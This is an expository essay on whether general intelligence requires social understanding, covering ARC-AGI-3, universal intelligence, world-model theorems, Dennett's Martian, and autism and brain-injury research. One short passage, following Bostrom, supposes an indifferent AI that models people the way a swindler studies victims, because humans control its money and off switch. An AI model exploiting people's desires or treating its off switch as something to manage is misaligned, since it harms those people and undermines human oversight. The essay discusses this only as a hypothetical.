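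The current test based on his ideas is a set of small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out the rules and the aim by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, and thinking between moves does not affect it. The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", but they kept "agentness", the recognition that some objects act with intent and pursue goals.

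Agentness is a very small part of social understanding. Suppose a red square follows a blue one around a maze. A player who sees this as a chase can predict what the red square will do in a maze with different walls. The player has to recognise a goal, but needn't suppose that the red square believes anything or is angry. Another player might predict the same movements by treating the blue square as a magnet. The design rules also don't require every game to contain a pursuer, so a player who never noticed a goal might still do fairly well.

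Chollet kept agentness, the idea that other things have goals, because he wants a fair comparison between people and machines. People bring this idea to any new game, so a machine without it would start at a disadvantage. That doesn't show that learning would be impossible without it, though Hawkins's opponents might argue that it does, because Chollet set out to remove everything a learner could do without.

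When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game in it, and the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. If a system did well on the games, that would show that a machine can succeed on a test with no people in it. But if the system had learned from text that people wrote, as language models do, its success wouldn't show that a machine ignorant of people could also do well.

Chollet's definition is broader than his test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Humans can learn to calm a frightened patient, but the bridge-builder can't, so the bridge-builder would not be an AGI even with a perfect score on the games. A machine that had never met anyone could still qualify if it would learn about people as fast as we do. But if children are born with a special capacity for understanding others, as Spelke and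 Kinzler's possible fifth system would suggest, a machine without it might need far more experience to understand people as well, and would then be too inefficient to qualify.

### Is the disagreement only about words?

One could object that this is only a matter of word choice, since people can define "general intelligence" as they like, and whether they call the bridge-builder generally intelligent doesn't affect how good its bridges are.

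The objection is right that a definition can't establish what a machine is able to learn. The lists are also limited as evidence because they are based on humans. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their list on people because people are the only known example of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues took theirs from research on human cognition. People are social, so a list of human abilities will probably include social ones whether or not the other abilities depend on them.

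Some definitions suit a given purpose better than others. Suppose a government wants to know when machines could take over teaching, nursing and sales. If its definition of general intelligence doesn't require social understanding, a machine could meet the definition before it could do those jobs. Someone worried about AI systems manipulating people also has reason to include social ability. Morris and colleagues lean towards testing for persuasion and deception, though they acknowledge that this is controversial, because a public test might help someone build a system that is good at them.

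Including social understanding in the definition would be a mistake for a researcher who wants to find out whether learning depends on it, because that would assume the answer. Chollet's approach suits this purpose better, because it separates what a learner starts with from how well it learns. A narrow definition also suits Hawkins's explanation of how the neocortex models the world, but it suits his discussion of machines that could take on any task less well, since many tasks involve people.

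People may also choose a definition to get the verdict they want. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives Hendrycks and colleagues partial credit for taking their broad abilities from a theory they cannot revise to suit themselves. But they chose the weights and the rule for combining scores themselves, and the paper argues that anyone making such choices has to disclose them. The two points for theory of mind are one such choice. Someone who wanted the bridge-builder to fail badly could raise them to ten and cite Burnell and colleagues, while someone who wanted it to pass could cut them to zero and cite the sixteen abilities in the older theory.

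If general intelligence, as people ordinarily understand it, only has to extend to many different kinds of task, the bridge-builder seems to qualify. It could take up geology or chip design from scratch and soon outperform most specialists in either. This definition doesn't require ability at every kind of task, and we don't deny that a person is generally intelligent because they are hopeless at one large kind. A definition that did require ability at every kind would exclude the bridge-builder, but it would also exclude most people.

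## When an agent must model the people around it

Most of the definitions above depend on somebody's choice of which abilities to count. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that choice by scoring an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

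Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything it has seen and done. The environment, μ, is everything outside the agent. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the agent's situation is. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Σ adds up the weighted results, and the total, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low total because it does superbly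 in one environment but badly in nearly all the others.

The sum includes other agents because they are part of the environment. A noughts-and-crosses opponent that never loses has a short program, since it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every continuation. A pursuer that chases the agent round a grid and a rival that always bids one more than the agent's last bid also have short programs. Short programs carry more weight than long ones, and an agent that could never learn what an opponent would do next would lose reward in all these environments. A high scorer must therefore be able to learn how other agents behave. But it doesn't need to know anything about humans beforehand, because it enters each environment without being told which one it is. Knowing how humans bid would help it against a human but might mislead it against the rival that follows a rule.

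Legg and Hutter describe the agent with the highest possible score, which they call AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, favours the simpler ones that fit its experience, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. AIXI starts with no special knowledge of people. If it operated among them, it would learn about them as it would about anything else, which is close to Hawkins's view that people are just part of the world. Nobody could build AIXI, though, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general.

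The bridge-builder from the last section, which can never learn what people believe or want, might still score well. Describing a person takes far more bits than describing a noughts-and-crosses player. If the simplest environment with a person in it took a million bits, its weight would be 2 to the power of minus a million, and failing there would barely lower the bridge-builder's score. The score would fall much more if the bridge-builder couldn't learn about simple agents either. Υ thus depends on a general ability to predict agents but hardly at all on understanding humans. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing what our own senses detect.

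These weights are open to dispute. They depend on a "reference machine", the computer that runs the programs, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing it can change which of two agents scores higher. Someone could choose a machine with a full description of a human being in its memory. Environments with people would then need only short programs, so they would receive large weights. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines, which would exclude this one, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to pick the simplest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their reason for favouring simple environments.

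### The good regulator theorem

Υ measures only results, so it leaves open whether an agent needs a model of its environment to get them. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that it does, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within limits, such as a thermostat controlling the temperature of a room. If the claim held for systems that include people, anything that ran a building site well would have to be a model of the people on it.

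Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than its title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it applies only to regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *General agents contain world models*. On their account, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby then interpret this set of responses as a model. But the response could be the same for every state. For example, a crane that never moves will never swing into anyone, but it does the same thing whether a worker is asleep or about to run underneath it, so it would be odd to call its response a model of the worker.

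The assumptions are also highly unlikely to hold in real settings, according to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). One of them, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), is that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and nobody knows another person's state perfectly. The claim in the title still has support despite these problems, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts it in full.

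Virgo and colleagues replace the earlier theorem with a proof that whenever an agent keeps things within limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as its sensors respond. The new theorem covers many more systems, but the observer supplies the beliefs, and they can be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the motionless crane as having a single, unchanging belief that the site is in some state or other. The new theorem therefore can't show that a machine has to represent what a worker wants.

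### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind get a stronger result by considering an agent that can pursue many goals instead of one. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is loosely defined. Richens and colleagues define it as a set of estimates, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

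The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With δ = 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent would.

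Under these assumptions, someone who knows how the agent responds to different goals can work out any of the environment's probabilities. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent bets. Suppose a robot has a generator that starts on 20 per cent of pulls. The robot will pull the cord 100 times, and its first move commits it to a goal of either at most *r* starts or more than *r*. If *r* is 5, it should choose "more than 5". If *r* is 40, it should choose "at most 40". As *r* goes up, a perfect robot switches goals at about 20, so an observer who sees where it switches can work out the 20 per cent. A robot without this information somewhere in its rules for acting couldn't place the bets correctly. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

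The formula indicates how much the agent must know. If the true probability is 0.2 and the agent is at least half as good as a perfect one, its behaviour reveals the probability to within 0.08 when it can handle goals of up to 101 steps, and to within 0.008 when it can handle goals of up to 10,001 steps. For an agent that rarely fails at long goals, the error shrinks roughly in line with δ/√n + 1/n. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only immediate goals can perform perfectly without any such model.

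Rare events are different because the margin can be larger than the probability itself. If an event happens 1 per cent of the time, the margin for the 101-step agent is about 0.02, so the agent might not know that the event ever happens.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. They caution that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or what the agent can be said to know.

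Any people in the environment are part of what the agent has to predict. On a busy building site, an agent that met all the theorem's conditions would have to carry information about how likely a worker is to step into its path. On an empty site, it would need only the probabilities for rock, weather and machinery. The theorem therefore fits Hawkins's remark that what a machine models depends on its job. The bets in the proof don't involve a second agent.

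A real building site doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, though. Nobody can bring a dead worker back to life, so the robot can't get from every state to every other. Workers also learn, so the probabilities change. And the theorem covers only environments that the agent can see completely, but the robot can't see what a worker wants. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

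### Hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to environments with hidden states and to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below a half. Surprisingly, even if every state looked the same to the agent, it would still have to know the probabilities of moving between them.

This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. Suppose the hidden state is whether a worker is content, and the robot has to bet on how often, in 100 tries, a cup of tea will cheer up a discontented worker. To bet correctly, it has to know how well tea works. But it doesn't have to know whether the worker in front of it is content. After placing its bet, it can act at random, because the goal has no deadline. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising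 it.

He also explains that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent need not know the hidden world, and that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. Whether a robot must know about desires therefore depends partly on its goals. The extended theorem could apply to a robot whose goal is to keep the workers content, but not to one that only has to avoid hitting them, because the robot can observe a collision. Knowing what the workers want might still help the second robot.

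### A worker beside a trench

Imagine a robot levelling the floor of a trench, with a worker on one side and a tool on the other. The worker wants the tool with probability 0.2. If he wants it, he glances toward it with probability 0.9 and steps into the trench with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. Once we know whether he wants the tool, knowing whether he glanced toward it doesn't change the probability that he will step in.

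Before a worker glances at the tool, the chance that he will step in is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. Of 100 such workers, 20 want the tool, and 18 of those glance at it. The other 80 don't want it, but 24 of them glance anyway. So 18 of the 42 who glance, or 43 per cent, want the tool. The chance that a worker who has glanced will step in is therefore 0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.05, or 0.37.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100, stopping carries a penalty of 30, and a step always leads to a collision if the robot keeps going. Before the glance, continuing has an expected penalty of 20, so the robot should keep going. After the glance, the expected penalty is 37, so it should stop.

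A second robot has no concept of wanting. It has only learned from experience that people step after 37 per cent of glances. It makes the same estimate as the first robot and stops at the same moment, so nobody watching could tell them apart.

Then someone takes the tool away while the worker watches. The first robot works out that he no longer has a tool to fetch, and lowers its estimate to 0.05. The second robot's estimate is still 0.37, so it keeps stopping needlessly at every glance. It could eventually correct this by keeping separate records for when the tool is there and when it isn't. But it would have to watch many workers before the new record became useful, and start again after the next change.

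The second robot's mistakes can also be dangerous. If the foreman tells the worker to fetch the tool, a robot that models desires and understands the order might put the chance that he wants the tool at 90 per cent. The chance that he steps in is then 47 per cent even if he doesn't glance, so the robot should stop. The second robot keeps going because, in its experience, only 8 per cent of workers who don't glance step in.

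Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. In the trench example, wanting the tool causes both the glance and the step. If a loud bang makes every worker look across the trench, the chance of a step stays at 0.20, but the second robot would treat the look like any other glance and stop.

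Modelling desires without beliefs can be worse than modelling neither. Suppose that someone takes the tool while the worker is at lunch, and a heap of soil hides the place where it was. When he comes back, he still wants the tool and glances that way, but can't see that it has gone. Like Sally in the Sally-Anne test, he falsely believes the object is still there, so the chance that he takes a step is still 0.37. A robot that models his desire but not his belief assumes that nobody will go to fetch a missing tool, so it puts the chance at 0.05 and keeps going. A robot that models neither, and predicts steps only from glances, stops.

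Cognitive scientists such as Chris Baker have studied this kind of inference, which they call inverse planning. Richens and colleagues explain that planning uses a goal and a model of the world to produce actions, while inverse planning uses the actions and the model to work out the goal. A single action rarely reveals the goal. The worker may be looking at the tool or at his lunch box beside it, and a robot might have to see what he does after someone moves the lunch box to find out which. More generally, Richens and colleagues cite a result that an observer can fully determine what an agent finds rewarding only by knowing how it would act in several environments. Driverless cars face a much harder version of this problem with pedestrians.

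On an empty site, neither the record of glances nor the model of desire affects how well the robot levels the trench.

### Dennett's Martian

The second robot did badly because it knew so little, and a machine that knew enough physics might not need to think about desires. Dennett (1981) discusses a case like this in *True Believers* and credits it to the philosopher Robert Nozick.

Daniel Dennett holds that we predict each other by the intentional strategy. We treat a person as rational, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to act on it. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs. Nozick objected by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the movements of particles, without needing to think of us as having beliefs. The worry, as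 *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains, is that whether we have beliefs would then depend on who was observing us.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But they wouldn't notice that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

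He then imagines a contest between a human and a Martian, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. They learn that someone is bringing the boss home within the hour and should pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and the human's success would look like magic to it.

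The Martian predicts what Mrs Gardner will do without representing what she believes, wants or feels, so it doesn't have social understanding as defined at the start, however accurate it is. Someone might reply that this is a quibble if the Martian never makes a mistake. It would even predict correctly in the heap of soil case, because the worker's false belief makes some physical difference to his brain, and the Martian tracks every particle in it. But it couldn't give the simple explanation that he stepped in because he thought the tool was still there.

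The reply works for an imaginary Martian but not for any machine we could build, which would have to simplify. Modelling desires can make prediction much simpler. If a robot watches a worker for *k* kinds of behaviour, each either present or absent, it needs 2^k − 1 numbers to record how often every combination occurs. If one desire accounts for all the connections between the behaviours, the robot needs only 2k + 1 numbers to record how common the desire is and how likely each behaviour is with and without it. The complete record is smaller for just the glance and the step, at 3 numbers against 5, but for ten kinds of behaviour it takes 1,023 numbers against 21. A machine that has to predict people in many situations with limited memory is therefore likely to end up with something that functions like a desire, whether or not its builders intended it to.

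One could still doubt that a single number in a robot's memory represents a desire. Dennett has similar doubts about a thermostat. He says it has no concept of heat, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But if engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, its internal states would fit fewer and fewer other uses, and eventually we would say that it had beliefs about the temperature of the room. By the same reasoning, we would have more reason to say that the robot's number represents a desire if it also fell when someone lent the worker a spare tool, and if the robot could use it to predict when the worker would be annoyed. There may be no exact point at which this becomes understanding. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief have meaning only in approximate theories,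 and that it is a mistake to demand a precise test for every possible case.

Dennett also makes a stronger claim that would count against Hawkins. By competing with a human, the Martian already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that we can imagine Martians who don't see *us* as having beliefs and desires, but not Martians who lack those concepts, because beings that observe, theorise and communicate must see themselves in those terms. If he is right, any general intelligence that communicates will have at least the basic concepts needed to understand people. His argument is less convincing for a machine that works alone. A robot on Mars could compare two designs for a roof and build the cheaper one without representing itself as wanting a roof.

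### Modelling people without caring about them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent agent might be completely indifferent to people. It could still gain by modelling them. In the trench example, the 100 could be just the cost of a bent blade, excluding the worker's injuries. A robot that ignores glances and keeps going loses 20 per worker on average, while one that stops at every glance loses 17. Once the tool is gone, the robot that stops at every glance loses 12.5 per worker, and the one that models desire loses 5.

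A machine could therefore benefit from understanding people without caring about them, as a swindler does when he studies lonely widows. People on Earth control the electricity, the money and the machine's off switch, so knowing what they want would help it with almost any goal. That makes social understanding useful but not necessary. A robot that met one worker a year might lose less from an occasional accident than from learning to predict him, and a robot alone on Mars would gain nothing from understanding people until a crew arrived.

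## Evidence from people: ability tests, autism and brain injury

Psychologists have compared people's scores on intelligence tests with their scores on tests of understanding others since at least the 1930s. People who do well on one tend to do well on the other, though there are many exceptions.

Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a common test of social understanding, uses 36 photographs showing only the area around a person's eyes. For each photograph, the participant picks one of four words, such as "terrified", "upset", "annoyed" or "arrogant". *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 results from 3,583 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between scores on this test and intelligence. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence are also in the top half on the eyes test, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated.

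Verbal and non-verbal ability mattered equally, although Baker and colleagues had expected verbal ability to matter more because participants choose between words. Other tests give similar results. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and accuracy in judging other people, based on 38 samples with 2,988 participants. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.22 between general mental ability and emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions.

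Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, asked whether ability with people is separate from ability with things. They pooled 87 studies with 24,627 participants, using tests of social understanding that had right and wrong answers and excluding self-ratings. The thing-centred tests covered numbers, shapes in space and abstract patterns. After correcting for unreliable tests, they found an average correlation of 0.74 among thing-centred abilities, 0.43 among people-centred abilities, and only 0.29 between the two groups. Skill with numbers therefore predicts skill with shapes much better than it predicts skill with people.

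The people-centred tests may not measure a single ability, though. Tests of social intelligence correlated at only 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence, no higher than their correlation with thing-centred tests. Also, most of the samples were college students, who differ less in intelligence than the whole population does. This tends to make correlations look smaller.

MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reported a much larger figure, 0.80, for the link between emotional intelligence and general intelligence. It comes from one of the two statistical models that adequately fitted the results of 688 college students, who took tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory retrieval, and of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional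 Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, used different tests with 830 people and found further support for placing emotional intelligence among the mental abilities.

The 0.80 is higher partly because it estimates the strength of the link between what the emotion tests have in common and what all the tests have in common, rather than the correlation between two test scores. Chance errors weaken correlations between test scores, as when a student misjudges a photograph because the face reminds her of her aunt, but the model is designed to filter them out. Even a link of 0.80 leaves about a third of the differences in emotional intelligence unexplained, since 0.80 squared is 0.64.

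### Why correlations can't settle the question

Nearly all tests of mental ability correlate positively with each other, typically at 0.30 to 0.50, as Bryan and Mayer explain. Charles Spearman thought this was because the tests all draw on one general intelligence, while L. L. Thurstone argued for several distinct abilities. Most psychologists now accept parts of both views. A modest correlation between reading people's eyes and doing arithmetic is therefore roughly what we would expect from any two mental tests, and people don't usually infer from such correlations that one ability requires the other.

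Good schooling or a good memory could improve both reasoning and social understanding, so the two could be correlated without either depending on the other. Similarly, people with a strong grip in one hand tend to have a strong grip in the other, because both depend on size, health and exercise, but someone who loses her left hand can still grip with her right. Social understanding could also depend on intelligence, rather than the reverse, if people need intelligence to work out what others feel.

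A weak correlation doesn't show that the abilities are independent either. Nobody can think without oxygen, yet differences in blood oxygen among healthy people reveal little about their intelligence, because nearly everyone has enough. General intelligence might likewise require only a basic level of social understanding, which almost everyone who takes these tests has reached. To find out, researchers would have to look for people who haven't reached it.

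### Autism and the Sally-Anne test

In the 1980s some psychologists thought they had found such people. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the Sally-Anne test to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing preschool children. On average, the autistic children were nearly 12 with an IQ of 82, the children with Down's syndrome were nearly 11 with an IQ of 64, and the preschoolers were about four and a half. On a vocabulary test, the autistic children did about as well as a typical five-year-old, and the children with Down's syndrome about as well as a typical child of almost three.

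Each child watched the scene twice. The marble ended up in Anne's box the first time and in the experimenter's pocket the second. Every child correctly said where the marble was and where it had been at the start. When the experimenter asked where Sally would look, 23 of the 27 preschoolers and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome gave the right answer both times, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. The other 16 pointed both times to where the marble really was, so they were neither guessing nor just repeating their first answer.

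Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group don't use a theory of mind, and that this failure is separate from general ability. Their evidence for the second conclusion was that the children with Down's syndrome scored lower on the ability tests than the autistic children but did well on the Sally-Anne test. They acknowledged that the four autistic children who passed might have a theory of mind. Those four were fairly average for the group in age and ability.

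One possible objection is that the Sally-Anne test would be hard even if it didn't involve a mind. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes an instant photograph of the ball in a basket, and Anne then moves the ball to a box. Before seeing the picture, the child has to say where the ball will be in it. The photograph is out of date, like Sally's belief in the original test, but the child doesn't have to think about what anyone believes. According to Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, two studies found that autistic children did well on this task. This suggests that their difficulty with the Sally-Anne test was with beliefs in particular.

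Baron-Cohen and colleagues then compared intuitive psychology with intuitive physics, the everyday understanding of how objects and machines work. They tested 15 boys aged 8 to 14 who had Asperger syndrome and at least average intelligence. Asperger syndrome was a diagnosis for people who met the criteria for autism but had no early delay in language or thinking. The boys did worse than a comparison group at intuitive psychology and better at intuitive physics. An earlier survey of 1,000 families had found that fathers and grandfathers of children with autism or Asperger syndrome were more than twice as likely to be engineers as those of children with other disabilities.

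These results seem to support Hawkins, though the tests may not show that these boys had almost no social understanding. If a boy with almost none grew up to be a good engineer, he would be a counterexample to the claim that learning requires social understanding.

### Failed replications and the role of language

*Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) argues that the claim has little reliable evidence and harms autistic people. Some of its strongest evidence concerns a second early study by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1986), in which children had to arrange four pictures into a story. In one set, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear from behind her, and she turns round open-mouthed. The autistic children did much worse than the others on stories like this.

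Researchers often report such a gap in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. The original gap was 1.71, which is very large. Gernsbacher and Yergeau know of four teams that repeated the study with the same pictures. None found a significant difference, and the gap in their combined results was 0.04. In another test, Strange Stories, people explain why a character told a white lie or said something sarcastic, for instance. The gap on that test shrank from 1.70 in the early studies to 0.23 in more than a dozen replications. Several teams have also failed to find that autistic children do significantly worse on false-belief tests like the Sally-Anne test.

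The 1986 study also provided some of the evidence that autistic children are especially good at intuitive physics. They were almost perfect at ordering pictures of events such as a rock rolling down a hill, while typically developing children got fewer than half of these sequences right. The low score is odd, because the researchers considered these the simplest pictures, and the typically developing children were nearly perfect on the stolen teddy bear pictures. In a footnote, Baron-Cohen and colleagues concede that the autistic children may have done better just because they were older.

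False-belief tests also require a child to follow a spoken story and answer a spoken question. In one study that Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite, vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation in scores. Children who are deaf or blind or have language impairments are also more likely to fail, as are typically developing children with fewer siblings. But vocabulary can't easily explain the 1985 result, since the autistic children knew more words than the children with Down's syndrome. They might still have had more trouble understanding what the experimenter meant by the question, which a vocabulary test doesn't measure.

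The tests also agree poorly with each other. Across 27 samples, Gernsbacher and Yergeau report an average correlation of 0.09 between Strange Stories and the eyes test. Baker and colleagues cite 0.29 from an earlier analysis of their own, which also included a test of spotting social blunders. Either figure is low for tests that are supposed to measure the same ability. In many studies, scores also fail to predict empathy or everyday social skills. These results are a reason to be wary of using low scores to show that someone lacks the ability.

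In other experiments, autistic people understood others well. In some, autistic preschoolers worked out what an adult was trying to do, and in one of these the children were also motivated to help. In another, researchers secretly filmed autistic adults meeting someone and found them as good as other adults at inferring what that person was thinking and feeling.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau are arguing a case, however, and some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a list of studies with no significant result doesn't prove that no difference exists. Pooling the studies helps, but for the picture stories the pooled result is still compatible with autistic people scoring anywhere from 0.69 standard deviations below other people to 0.61 above. For Strange Stories, the range is 0.48 below to 0.02 above, which is compatible with a moderate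 difference but not with one close to the original difference.

### The double empathy problem

In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher who studies autism, proposed that many of the difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people arise because each group has trouble understanding the other. He called this the "double empathy problem". Psychologists had mostly attributed these difficulties to a defect in autistic people.

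*Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* describes newer research suggesting that autistic people's apparent deficits in theory of mind may apply only to understanding people who aren't autistic. Similarly, a Finn and a Brazilian might each misjudge how keen the other is to talk, but a psychologist who tested both only on Brazilian conversations might wrongly conclude that the Finn has no theory of mind. Another problem is that nobody knows the right answers to some tests. The creators of a children's version of the eyes test admitted that they didn't know what the children in its photographs had been feeling.

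Milton's proposal fits the distinction between knowing about minds and being able to learn about them. An autistic person who has spent her life among people who think differently from her might know less about them than they know about each other, and still be no worse at learning about minds in general.

### What the autism studies still support

Some average differences between autistic and non-autistic people have held up better than others. *Mentalising Moderates the Link between Autism Traits and Current Gender Dysphoric Features* reports that the eyes test clearly distinguishes the two groups even when researchers match them closely for verbal ability. Verbal ability therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, though Milton's mismatch could still contribute to it if most of the eyes belong to non-autistic people. The theory's claims have also become more modest in places. *The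 "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test*, a study of about 400 men and women with autism, describes theory of mind as impaired "to varying degrees", a much weaker claim than that autistic people lack it.

This is enough to show that a person can be very good at reasoning about things while being well below average at reading faces. A definition of general intelligence that required average skill at reading faces would exclude some excellent engineers. These people also learned mathematics and mechanics without *ordinary* social understanding, which is some evidence against the claim that learning requires it.

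But everyone in these studies had some social understanding. Even the 16 children who failed the 1985 test understood the experimenter's questions and correctly answered the ones about where the marble was. They had learned to speak from other people, and a child who learns the word "marble" from her father presumably has some idea of what he is pointing at. Researchers could hardly test someone with no social understanding this way, because they couldn't explain the test. So the studies don't rule out that intelligence requires a minimum of social understanding, which all these children had.

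### Damasio's patients

The autism studies concern understanding other people's states of mind. Brain injuries have provided the best-known evidence on whether intelligence requires *having* emotions.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, such patients keep average intelligence and memory but can't make sensible decisions in daily life. They choose what is attractive now and give too little weight to the consequences, which researchers have described as short-sightedness about the future.

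Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily), which *Unconscious knowledge* describes as the scientific version of a gut feeling. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain links that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. When a similar choice comes up, the brain revives the feeling, or some trace of it, and the person avoids the choice before thinking it through. On this theory, the damaged area is where the brain learns these links. A patient could therefore list the risks of lending money to a dishonest friend and still lend it, because nothing about the plan feels wrong.

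If Damasio is right, Hawkins's division between a neocortex that models the world and an old brain that supplies emotion is harder to apply than it looks. The damaged area is part of the neocortex, and on Damasio's theory it connects knowledge with feeling. The patients still have an old brain but have lost some of the neocortex that receives its signals, so they don't show how a neocortex works without an old brain.

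### The Iowa Gambling Task

To test the theory, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know how the decks differ. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payments, which repeat the following pattern in every ten cards:

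| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | lose $250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | win $250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | win $250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from decks A and B to C and D, while the patients preferred A and B throughout. Bechara and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, healthy players showed a reaction before drawing from a risky deck. Damasio took this as evidence that their brains were "signaling the relative badness of the particular deck" before the card turned (quoted in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*). He and his colleagues claimed that these signals guided players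 before they knew enough about the decks to choose well.

In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that claim. They questioned players in more detail during the game and argued that players usually knew which decks were better by the time they began choosing them. If so, ordinary knowledge could explain the good choices, and the sweating might result from knowing that a deck is dangerous. The two sides answered each other in 2005, and Chiu, Huang and colleagues returned to the same data in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022).

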